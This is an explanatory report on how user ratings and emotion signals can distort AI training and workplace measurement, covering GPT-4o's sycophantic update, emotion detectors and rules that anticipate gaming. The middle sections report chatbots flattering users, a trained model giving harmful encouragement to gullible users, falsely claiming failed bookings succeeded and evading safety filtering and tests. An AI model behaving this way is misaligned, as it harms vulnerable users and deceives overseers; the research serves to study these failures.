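In the best-known case of chatbot sycophancy, users' approval misled OpenAI both during training and in the tests before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also encouraged people's doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

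The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

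Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction and optimised for immediate gratification. OpenAI's account also suggests that users' ratings gained influence, but describes this as an unintended result of combining several changes.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used as a reward in training. If people like flattery, a flattering chatbot will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when such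 trials look good.

People may also approve of a reply and regret following it later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looked for conversations in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and found that users tended to rate these favourably. The risk to beliefs came most often from the chatbot sycophantically agreeing with what users already thought. Users sought reassurance, received it and built further claims on it. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the chatbot had drafted or helped with, and many regretted it immediately. Such cases were very rare, but if a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, the training data would have recorded a success and not the regret.

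### Manipulating a small minority

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the users' satisfaction. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

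The researchers tested four situations. Users asked for support with a personal problem, asked whether to do something harmful, asked political questions, or tried to book something through a system that failed without their knowledge. The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model began producing them within a few rounds of training. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also told users it had made bookings when the system had returned an error.

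The researchers then made the support conversations more realistic, so that only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could read notes about each user, and some notes described the user as gullible. After training, it gave harmful encouragement to the gullible users and behaved well with almost everyone else.

Even a small group of gullible users can affect how a chatbot trained on ratings behaves. Suppose 98 users in 100 rate good advice 1 and harmful encouragement −1, while the two gullible users rate good advice 0 and harmful encouragement 1. Good advice for everyone averages 0.98, and harmful encouragement for everyone averages −0.96. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can get the highest average, 1.00, by giving good advice to the 98 and harmful encouragement to the other two, because harming the two doesn't lower its ratings from the 98.

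Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it made the problem subtler in the booking conversations, where the chatbot stopped lying about having made a booking and instead tried to talk users out of wanting one. When a booking failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring.

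Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The model trained with 2 per cent gullible users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety training sometimes improved the scores without making the model less harmful in the support conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice, and the notes made the gullible ones easy to recognise. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gullible and the clues were subtler, the model could still learn to target them, though in some cases less accurately. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how many real users would reward bad advice.

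### Inferring satisfaction without a button

Because so few people press a feedback button, developers have looked for signs of satisfaction in what users say and do. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations that people had rated on a five-point scale. Their program at Google DeepMind measured how long pauses lasted, how often the chatbot repeated itself, and how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal. It converted each message into numbers representing its meaning, then made predictions from the messages' timing and how far apart they were in meaning.

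Given two conversations with different ratings, the program identified the better-rated one 68 per cent of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts did so 70 per cent of the time, and combining the two methods raised this to 80 per cent. Gooding and Grefenstette propose using such a score as a reward, but their experiment tested only whether it predicted ratings. Training on it could bring back the problem with goodbyes. Longer conversations tended to have lower ratings in their data, so a chatbot might earn a better score by ending conversations early.

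Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. If someone then spends more than 30 seconds on one of the web pages below, the summary may have left the question unanswered, or it may have made the person curious to read more. The researchers trained a language model to interpret each action, such as a click or a reworded search, in context before estimating satisfaction.

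They tested it on searches from a commercial search engine whose users had rated the summary in a pop-up questionnaire. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the ratings, compared with about 0.41 for the best conventional method using behaviour and 0.37 for the best method using only the search and the summary. This is progress, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the estimates were wrong by more than one point on average on a five-point scale. They might be accurate enough to compare two versions of a search engine over millions of searches. But if they were used as a reward for the program that writes the summaries, the program could raise them considerably without making users more satisfied.

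Some developers reward changes in expressed emotion directly. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small recommendation chatbot trained partly on whether the user's wording became more positive after a recommendation. The researchers report a 17 per cent gain in satisfaction on one collection of conversations. But the users were simulated, and the researchers calculated satisfaction from engagement and positive wording, which they had also rewarded. The gain therefore shows that training raised these signals, but not whether real users would have been more satisfied.

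#### What praise can mean

Real users' praise can be misleading too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two large public collections. Later in the conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the chatbot's previous reply. Most of the feedback was negative, such as a reworded request or a complaint about a mistake, and praise was rare.

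In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Others used praise to encourage it to break its safety rules, so their compliments were a tactic more than a report of satisfaction. A company that rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some that the chatbot should not have given.

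Liu and colleagues also tried training on the content of complaints. If a user asked for labels on a chart, for example, a stronger language model rewrote the original answer to include them, and the new answer became a training example. This improved results on a test of short questions written by researchers but not on a test of longer, more complex requests. Liu and colleagues concluded that users' feedback is a noisy guide for training.

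### What users know that annotators don't

Companies that don't learn from users usually pay annotators to judge replies instead. Annotators follow the company's guidelines, often without knowing why the user asked, whereas the user knows whether the recipe worked, the code ran or the advice suited her family. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements are themselves only a substitute for what users want, and that the two groups often have different priorities. Users' reactions also cost almost nothing to collect and come from a much wider range of people. Even after its failed update, OpenAI described the thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

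Annotators are not necessarily a better source of feedback than users' reactions, because their judgements are noisy too. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies. The trained reward models agreed with a randomly selected annotator only about 60 per cent of the time, and only 71 to 73 per cent of the time when all three annotators agreed. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot could also learn to exploit annotators, since they have limited information and can make mistakes.

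*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) is the most direct answer to the claim that feedback is too noisy. The researchers took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply, and asked two language models to improve the reply with or without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when it saw the objection and 70 per cent when it did not. The smaller model fixed it 53 per cent of the time with the objection and 26 per cent without it.

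They also found that earlier research might have undervalued feedback because researchers often ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. The judge often seemed to favour general improvements in style over the correction the user had asked for.

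The exact percentages for real conversations are uncertain because the researchers used another language model to judge whether each revision had addressed the objection, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checkers' judgments. In a separate experiment with errors that the researchers had planted, the agreement was much better, and feedback still raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the smaller model's from 43 to 78 per cent. But that feedback was written by a language model with the error already identified, so it was probably clearer than most users' complaints.

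Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real complaints because they applied only to the person who made them. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then explain that it should be vegan, but that doesn't mean the chatbot should give everyone vegan recipes.

Even so, a specific complaint has an advantage over a heart reaction. If a user points out that a chart has no label on its vertical axis, the developer can check the chart and reward the chatbot for adding the label. A heart doesn't identify what the user liked, so the reward model has to infer it, and Meta's reward model learned to reward saying "bye", among other things.

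## What users do when they think an AI reads their mood

When a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions, users can choose their reactions to influence the training. Someone might give a heart to a dull answer because she wants more answers of that length, or withhold one from a funny reply because she doesn't want frequent jokes. She might also hide a bad mood if she expects the chatbot to treat her differently because of it.

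### An experiment with a music player

The best evidence that people adapt their reactions in this way comes from a study of music recommendations. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

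The researchers randomly varied what participants believed. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Before the second session, some participants read that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read nothing about how it worked. The player actually chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so the groups should have enjoyed them equally on average.

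| Belief | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes per session |
|---|---|---|
| The program mainly watches likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 |
| The program mainly watches listening time | No information | −3.0 |
| Personal recommendations will follow | No recommendations | +3.6 |

People who thought the program mainly tracked likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it mainly tracked listening time. People who expected recommendations skipped three more songs within the first five seconds than those who did not, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the program more information.

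People told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, and a desire to please the researchers is a weak explanation for that, since their instructions did not mention the buttons. It also doesn't easily explain why people expecting recommendations gave more, because each participant saw only one description of the study. People who often used music recommendation services reacted more strongly to the promise of recommendations (4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for others), perhaps because they cared more about getting good ones.

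These results show that people gave more feedback, but not that the feedback was false. Someone who enjoys ten songs and presses "like" on seven is as honest as someone who presses it on four. The evidence for misleading reactions comes from a survey after the experiment, which asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 per cent described doing so. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and its results varied widely. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the punk band Blink-182, hoping to hear similar bands. Others avoided pressing "like" on songs they enjoyed, to keep one like from filling their recommendations with similar songs.

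### Why the data mislead

In a simple model by Cen and colleagues, a naive user responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment, while a strategic user chooses responses that maximise total enjoyable listening over *T* songs, including those the program will pick because of earlier responses. If *T* is 1, the two behave identically. As *T* grows, a strategic user's likes depend more on what she thinks the program will do with them, so the same like can mean different things under different programs.

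A company that compares two programs by counting likes can therefore choose the worse one. Suppose listeners enjoy ten songs an hour under the old program and click "like" on 40 per cent of them, which makes four likes. The new program displays a message that likes improve recommendations, so listeners click "like" on 70 per cent of the songs they enjoy, but they enjoy only eight an hour. The company sees likes rise by 40 per cent, to 5.6 an hour, although listeners are enjoying fewer songs.

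Strategic reactions can still be useful for some purposes. The thumbs-up for Blink-182 was a reasonable way to ask for more punk, even though it falsely signaled enjoyment. A program could use it to choose songs but not to measure satisfaction.

The experiment was about music, little was at stake, and participants were told what the program tracked. Users of real services usually have to guess, as they do in the AI assessment effect, and they may guess differently about feelings than about songs.

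### ChatGPT's routing of emotional messages

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. This gave users a new reason to care how emotional they sounded. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found in tests that they followed safety guidelines more consistently. According to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, OpenAI was also facing lawsuits in the United States over claims that ChatGPT had helped a teenager to commit suicide.

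Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models during their conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switching applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", which sounds much broader than acute distress. It happened message by message, and ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

Many paying subscribers were angry. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the system off and often could not tell when it had switched. According to The Decoder, in one user's tests the system often redirected harmless messages that were merely emotional or personal, and some people found this patronising. OpenAI later began to show a note under some redirected replies, according to help text quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological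 depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. Such a note is fairer to users, but it also helps them learn which messages the system classifies as sensitive.

A user who dislikes having ChatGPT reroute her emotional messages has a reason to sound calmer than she feels. Nobody seems to have measured whether users changed their emotional wording because of the rerouting. The public evidence consists of complaints and informal tests, which suggest that some people were learning what the system reacted to. A proper study would compare the same users' messages before and after they learned of the rerouting, and include a group whose messages ChatGPT did not reroute.

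Two studies of the protest against the loss of GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred, do not fill this gap. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. But the posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, before the routing began. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage.

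*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 7.9 per cent were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to how the model behaved. This figure measures how often protesters complained about such changes, not how they wrote to ChatGPT.

Other research gives reasons to expect masking in some users but not in most. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that distressed people can experience a chatbot's sudden scripted safety message as rejection. Someone who felt rejected may be more guarded next time. But almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they told chatbots more when the chatbots seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few distrusted the empathy,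 including one who felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their frustration and ignored the problem behind it. These interviews were about privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about routing.

### When anger brings faster service

Automated phone systems can give callers an incentive to exaggerate irritation rather than hide it. In 2004, Shri Narayanan and Chul Min Lee at the University of Southern California had a program that distinguished irritated from normal speech with up to 85 per cent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Accentuate the Positive* (2004). It used the pitch, energy and duration of speech sounds, and the caller's words. The idea was to transfer impatient callers to a human before they hung up.

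Callers who knew that anger could get them an operator would have a reason to sound furious. Narayanan conceded this in *Escape from automated phone hell*, saying, "Certainly that will be the game to play." He proposed giving some angry callers better automated replies instead of an operator, so that sounding angry would not always work.

There is little evidence on how often callers swear at automated lines to reach a person. Ubergizmo's *Swearing at the customer service recording might put you ahead* (2012) relays the story of a Reddit user who swore at Apple's automated line and reached a person a few seconds later. The user might have been next in the queue anyway. But callers who believe such stories may swear at other automated lines, whether or not those systems detect anger.

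*Chatbots in Disguise* reports more direct evidence from two laboratory experiments about complaints on a food-delivery platform. Participants dealt with a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human, or an agent whose identity they did not know. Only the last group behaved strategically, reporting less negative emotion than the others but expressing more of it. They may have exaggerated to be safe, or expressing anger may have made them feel better. Either way, a program that judged them by their words would have overestimated their anger. People who knew they were dealing with an AI did not behave this way, so the presence of an AI alone does not seem to cause exaggeration.

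#### Why a better detector can make things worse

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, by Yifan Yu and colleagues, uses game theory to study companies that give limited resources to customers who seem upset. It concludes that a stronger AI is not always better for society. *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an account from Yu's business school, Texas McCombs, explains that an accurate detector encourages a "rat race" of exaggeration, while a noisier one can discourage people from exaggerating.

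In an invented example, a company gives a £10 voucher to customers its program labels angry. Acting angry takes effort and is embarrassing, so a calm customer will do it only if she expects to gain more than £3. With an accurate program, acting angry raises her chance of a voucher from 10 to 80 per cent. That is worth £7 on average, so she does it. With a noisy program, it raises her chance only from 35 to 55 per cent, which is worth £2, so she doesn't.

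The accurate program would not have this problem if it could distinguish acted anger from felt anger. Noise discourages acting, but the noisy program also gives vouchers to many calm customers and misses many angry ones. Whether it does less harm overall depends on how many people would otherwise exaggerate their anger.

### Frustration detectors in AI products

Detecting frustration in text can be much simpler. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code appeared to search users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user had been negative. The code used fixed text patterns, not a language model. Other firms sell similar tools, such as Agnost, which offers frustration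 detection and satisfaction scoring to companies that build AI agents.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American that the signal did not change Claude's replies. He described it as a "product health metric" that showed whether frustration was rising or falling between releases. If so, users had nothing to gain by swearing more or less. The count would still misclassify some individuals, flagging a programmer who wrote "this sucks" about her own code and missing one who was furious but polite. But it could track changes between releases reasonably well, as long as users kept expressing frustration in the same way.

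Publicity or a new use for the data could change those habits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in the same article that companies can start using a signal collected for one purpose in other parts of a product. Faster support for frustrated users, for example, would give people a reason to swear, while limits on abusive users' accounts would give them a reason to stop, however frustrated they were.

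### What masking costs

Masking matters most when a program is used to find people who need help. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's detector flags 80 per cent of distressed users who express their distress openly but only 10 per cent of those who mask it.

| Share who mask their distress | People flagged | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 |
| 30% | 590 | 410 |
| 60% | 380 | 620 |

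If masking rose from none to 30 per cent, the company would see about a quarter fewer flags. It might conclude that its users felt better, even though the same number were distressed and the detector now missed twice as many of them.

Safety systems can also miss distress that users do not hide. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents, but received no parental alerts. The test concerned alerts, not the choice of model.

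The missed cases can also affect the next version of the detector. With 30 per cent masking, 270 of the 410 missed people hid their distress. If annotators later see only calm wording in these conversations, they will label them as calm, and a new detector trained on those labels will learn to treat guarded messages as a sign of wellbeing. It might then flag fewer than the current 10 per cent of people who mask.

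A company might not notice in testing that its model misses masked distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company writes detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations, which it uses to train its models and track their performance. It adds that conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, so there are few examples to learn from. If such a guide described only openly expressed distress, both the training and the tests would leave out masked distress.

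Leaving doubtful reactions out of the training data solves part of the problem. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that trains a small language model on users' reactions. The system scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result, from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. It leaves out silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort, so it would not treat a distressed user's silence as approval. But if she hid her disappointment and wrote "That's perfect, thank you", her message would probably pass as a clear verdict, and the model would learn to give the next distressed user the same kind of reply that disappointed her.

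## Designs that keep an emotion measure informative

The call-centre employer can rarely stop workers from finding out that a program scores their warmth. But it can decide what depends on the score, how the program calculates the score and how much to tell workers about the method.

### Lowering the stakes

Workers have less reason to fake when less depends on the result, as in the smile game. An employer that wants to know how its staff feel could have an outside researcher collect the data and promise never to use it for pay, promotion or discipline. The employer could not then use the data to manage anyone or to find a particular worker who needs help.

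Workers also have to believe the promise, and some products give them reason to doubt it. *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a union federation's account of software that MetLife and Humana used in call centres. The software monitored whether workers sounded happy and receptive and suggested changes. It also sent supervisors a report on who had received the most suggestions, so a sensible worker would have treated the coaching as an appraisal.

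Averaging scores over a team weakens the incentive to fake. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a worker inflates her score in proportion to what each extra point earns her. If a bonus depends on the average of a team of 20, one extra point from her raises that average by only 0.05, so her incentive to fake falls to a twentieth of what it was, as does her incentive to be kinder to callers. Averages can also reveal individual scores. If a team of five averages 6, but averages 6.5 when one worker is on leave, a manager can work out that the absent worker scored 4.

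A supervisor whose bonus depends on the team's average score can still order everyone to smile. Averages can also have consequences for the people being rated, as they did when the freelance website published workers' average private scores.

The employer could instead show each worker only her own score. In one experiment, Uber drivers in Chicago improved with this kind of feedback, but their passengers' ratings still had consequences, so the experiment doesn't show how well private feedback works by itself. A worker who sees her warmth score every day also learns what raises it, which would matter if the employer later broke its promise.

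### A rule that expects people to react

Some employers will insist on using the score. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game with two moves. The scorer announces a rule, and each person then changes her features if the reward outweighs the effort or expense. The scorer should therefore pick the rule that will be most accurate after people have reacted, even if another rule fits the existing data better. Their example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates with success at school. If universities used it to admit students, families could buy books that nobody reads.

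Suppose the call centre has 400 workers whose unforced warmth is spread evenly from 50 to 90, and it wants to give a bonus to the 200 with at least 70. For each worker, the bonus is worth the effort of faking up to ten extra points. If the employer sets the cut-off at 70, the 300 workers at 60 or above will get the bonus. If it sets the cut-off at 80, only the intended 200 will find it worth reaching. But the 100 workers between 70 and 80 will have to fake an average of five points to get a bonus they already deserved, and any who refuse to fake won't get it.

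A higher cut-off works here because everyone finds faking equally hard. A natural actor who could fake 20 points with the same effort would get the bonus with an unforced warmth of 60. Hardt and colleagues show that a scorer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of faking follows certain patterns, but that the problem can be intractable for other patterns.

When people differ in their ability to fake, the employer can give the score less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, x = η + mβγ, a worker's score x is her natural warmth η plus an amount that depends on her gaming ability γ. Suppose the employer estimates each worker's warmth as β times her score and pays her accordingly. If warmth and gaming ability are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error of the estimate is

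(1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

The first term is the error from understating real differences in warmth. The second is the error from gaming. It rises steeply with β because a larger β both encourages gaming and gives the gamed points more influence. The table uses m = 1.

| How the employer chooses the weight | Weight (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the weight that was right for honest data | 1 | 1.00 |
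| Uses the weight that best fits the scores workers now produce | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the weight with the smallest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, the naive weight makes the score useless. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is even lower than the one that fits the gamed data. That weight is 0.68 here, and reducing it slightly hardly affects the fit but noticeably reduces gaming.

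The employer has to commit to this weight, because it will later be tempted to change it. Once workers respond to a weight of 0.59, their scores contain less gaming, and the weight that best fits the scores is 0.74. If workers expect the employer to switch, they will game more from the start, and the advantage disappears. A contract or a published formula could make the promise credible. The gain over simply fitting the data is modest here, and an employer would need to know a lot about its workers' gaming to find the right weight. Meta's chatbot developers found a similar compromise by trial when they gave users' heart reactions a small weight in training.

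### More indicators, random checks and secret criteria

An employer can also make the score harder to game by basing it on several signals. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses this kind of diversification along with randomisation, secrecy and choosing the criteria afterwards. Each makes gaming harder but has drawbacks. For instance, people learn best from a simple measure that gives immediate feedback, so they learn less from a complicated score that arrives at the end of the year.

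An employer can discourage faking by choosing at random which signal determines a bonus. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 to a worker, and faking any one signal takes effort she values at 3. If she knows that the bonus depends on her tone of voice, she fakes her tone. If the employer will instead draw one of five signals at random at the end of the month, faking her tone has only a one-in-five chance of affecting the bonus. That chance is worth 2 to her, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't fake it. The protection fails if she can predict the draw or if one act changes several signals, as a smile can change both her face and her voice. An honest worker may also resent losing her bonus because the employer happened to draw the signal that suits her least.

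Random checks protect best against gaming that leaves evidence. An auditor who reviewed the recordings unannounced could find that a worker had moved her microphone or passed difficult callers to a colleague. The auditor could not determine how she felt, because the recording of a forced "lovely to hear from you" is the same evidence the program used. Scoring a random tenth of her calls instead of all of them would not help much. She can't tell which calls count, so she has to act warm on every call, and her reward for doing so may be just as large. Unannounced checks do prevent her from saving her best behaviour for an inspection she knows about, as hospital staff seem to do when they can see the auditor.

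Undisclosed criteria work until people learn them, and Manheim expects that employees will almost always analyse the system that rewards them. Each bonus gives the call-centre workers a clue to the criteria, and they can compare their results. Secrecy can also reduce distortion in a measure that was poor to begin with. In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher bases grades on where pupils sit. The pupils distort the measure less if they don't know this, but their choice of seat would still be poor evidence of their work.

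The employer could also choose the criteria after the month ends, so that nobody can leak them beforehand. Workers may then suspect that the manager chose them to favour friends. Manheim notes that secrecy undermines trust and makes a measure seem less fair, and that even suspected manipulation can do more harm than the measure does good. An easier precaution is what Manheim calls pre-gaming: before introducing the measure, its designers imagine how people would cheat. At the call centre, an hour of this would probably reveal the microphone trick and the easy calls. Rewording the question, as the freelance website did with its rating scales, is also easy, though the benefits of both changes may wear off.

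### Retraining on data people have reacted to

Developers often retrain a model on recent data when it becomes inaccurate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse what happens when the model itself changes the data. They call a prediction performative if using it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of any model when each is tested on the data that people would produce in response to it.

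In the warmth formula, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. Suppose the employer starts with a weight of 1 and retrains every month on scores that workers produced under the previous weight. The weight falls to 0.5, rises to 0.8 because workers now game less, falls to 0.61, and gradually settles at 0.68. Retraining removes most of the original error, but the weight does not settle at 0.59 because the employer fits each new model as if workers would keep behaving as they did under the last one.

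Retraining may never settle. If gaming is easier, with m = 3, the weight goes from 1 to 0.1, then to 0.92 and 0.12, and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. Workers stop gaming when the score barely counts, so retraining raises its weight and they start again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model, and that a stable model is then close to an optimal one. That condition may not hold for an employer when the stakes are high and the signal is easy to fake.

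A stable model can also be uninformative to the employer. At stakes of 3 in the smile game, the program treats anyone who doesn't smile as discontented, so all the workers smile. When the employer retrains the program on these workers, it correctly estimates that 60 per cent of people who smile are content, so it looks well calibrated every month. But the data include nobody who doesn't smile, so retraining can't correct the assumption that keeps everyone smiling.

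The employer could learn more if it broke the cycle and promised to pay smiling workers only 0.5 more than the others. Half of the discontented workers would then stop pretending. Of 1,000 workers, the 200 who didn't smile would all be discontented, and 75 per cent of the 800 who smiled would be content. But retraining would undo this. In the new data, all the workers who didn't smile would be discontented, so the program would cut their pay to nothing and everyone would start smiling again.

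Retraining also requires fresh evidence of how people feel. If annotators saw only the faces, their labels would teach the program to accept convincing performances, just as labeling masked distress as calm would teach a chatbot's detector to miss it. Each month, an employer could exempt a random group of workers from any consequences of the measure, ask them confidentially how they feel, and use their data to estimate how much everyone else is faking their expressions. This would work only if the exempt workers believed they were exempt.

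### Measuring without telling people

Covert measurement removes people's awareness of being measured. With it, researchers found that intensive care staff used much less hand rub when they didn't know they were being observed. But this advantage ends once people discover the measurement. If the call-centre workers discovered a hidden wristband program or chair sensor, they would probably doubt the employer's next promise that a survey was anonymous, even if it was true.

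The law also limits what an employer can hide. California's penal code prohibits electronically recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and the state's privacy act lets people ask the businesses it covers why they collect personal information. Where emotion recognition is legal, the European Union's AI Act generally requires organisations that use it to inform the people exposed to it. Researchers sometimes hide the purpose of a measurement instead of its existence, as Fridlund did in his smiling experiment. They can explain the deception afterwards, but an employer that scores people every day has no natural moment to do so.

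It is less clear that openness must make a measure less accurate. One could argue that it must, because a worker who knows the program rewards raised cheeks can raise hers, much as the music listeners adapted to what they had read about the player.

Secrecy doesn't produce honest data either, because people act on their own guesses, as the experiments on AI assessors suggest. Disclosure could therefore make their scores more comparable. Workers also can't check whether an employer has kept its promise to give a secret score little weight. Publishing the rule lets them check, and in Frankel and Kartik's model a committed weight is more accurate than an uncommitted one.

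Some criteria remain useful after publication because people can meet them only by changing what the criteria are meant to measure. The Brazilian admissions exam came close to meeting this standard, but emotion measures offer few such criteria. Disclosure therefore reduces validity most when an employer publishes an easily faked criterion and pays people to meet it. Telling workers that they are being measured should reduce validity much less if nothing depends on the result, and the law usually requires this kind of disclosure.

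### Prohibiting the use

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have gone further and banned some emotion measures at work. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to a program that only analyzes the words in a worker's messages. It also doesn't cover detecting tiredness or pain, because the Act treats these as physical states.

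Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre, for example, may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The guidelines would also allow such a tool for an employee's personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the person's appraisal or promotion. The MetLife and Humana software reportedly lacked a similar separation of coaching from appraisal.

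Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data on their nervous systems. It applies to private and public employers, including cities and the University of California. The law sets no starting date, and California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) explains that such laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

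| | EU AI Act | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Work and education | Work |
| Signals covered | Biometric data, such as faces and voices | Any employee data that an AI surveillance tool collects |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Certain aircraft, space, military and security work; an unclear clause on safety |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation, in addition to other remedies |

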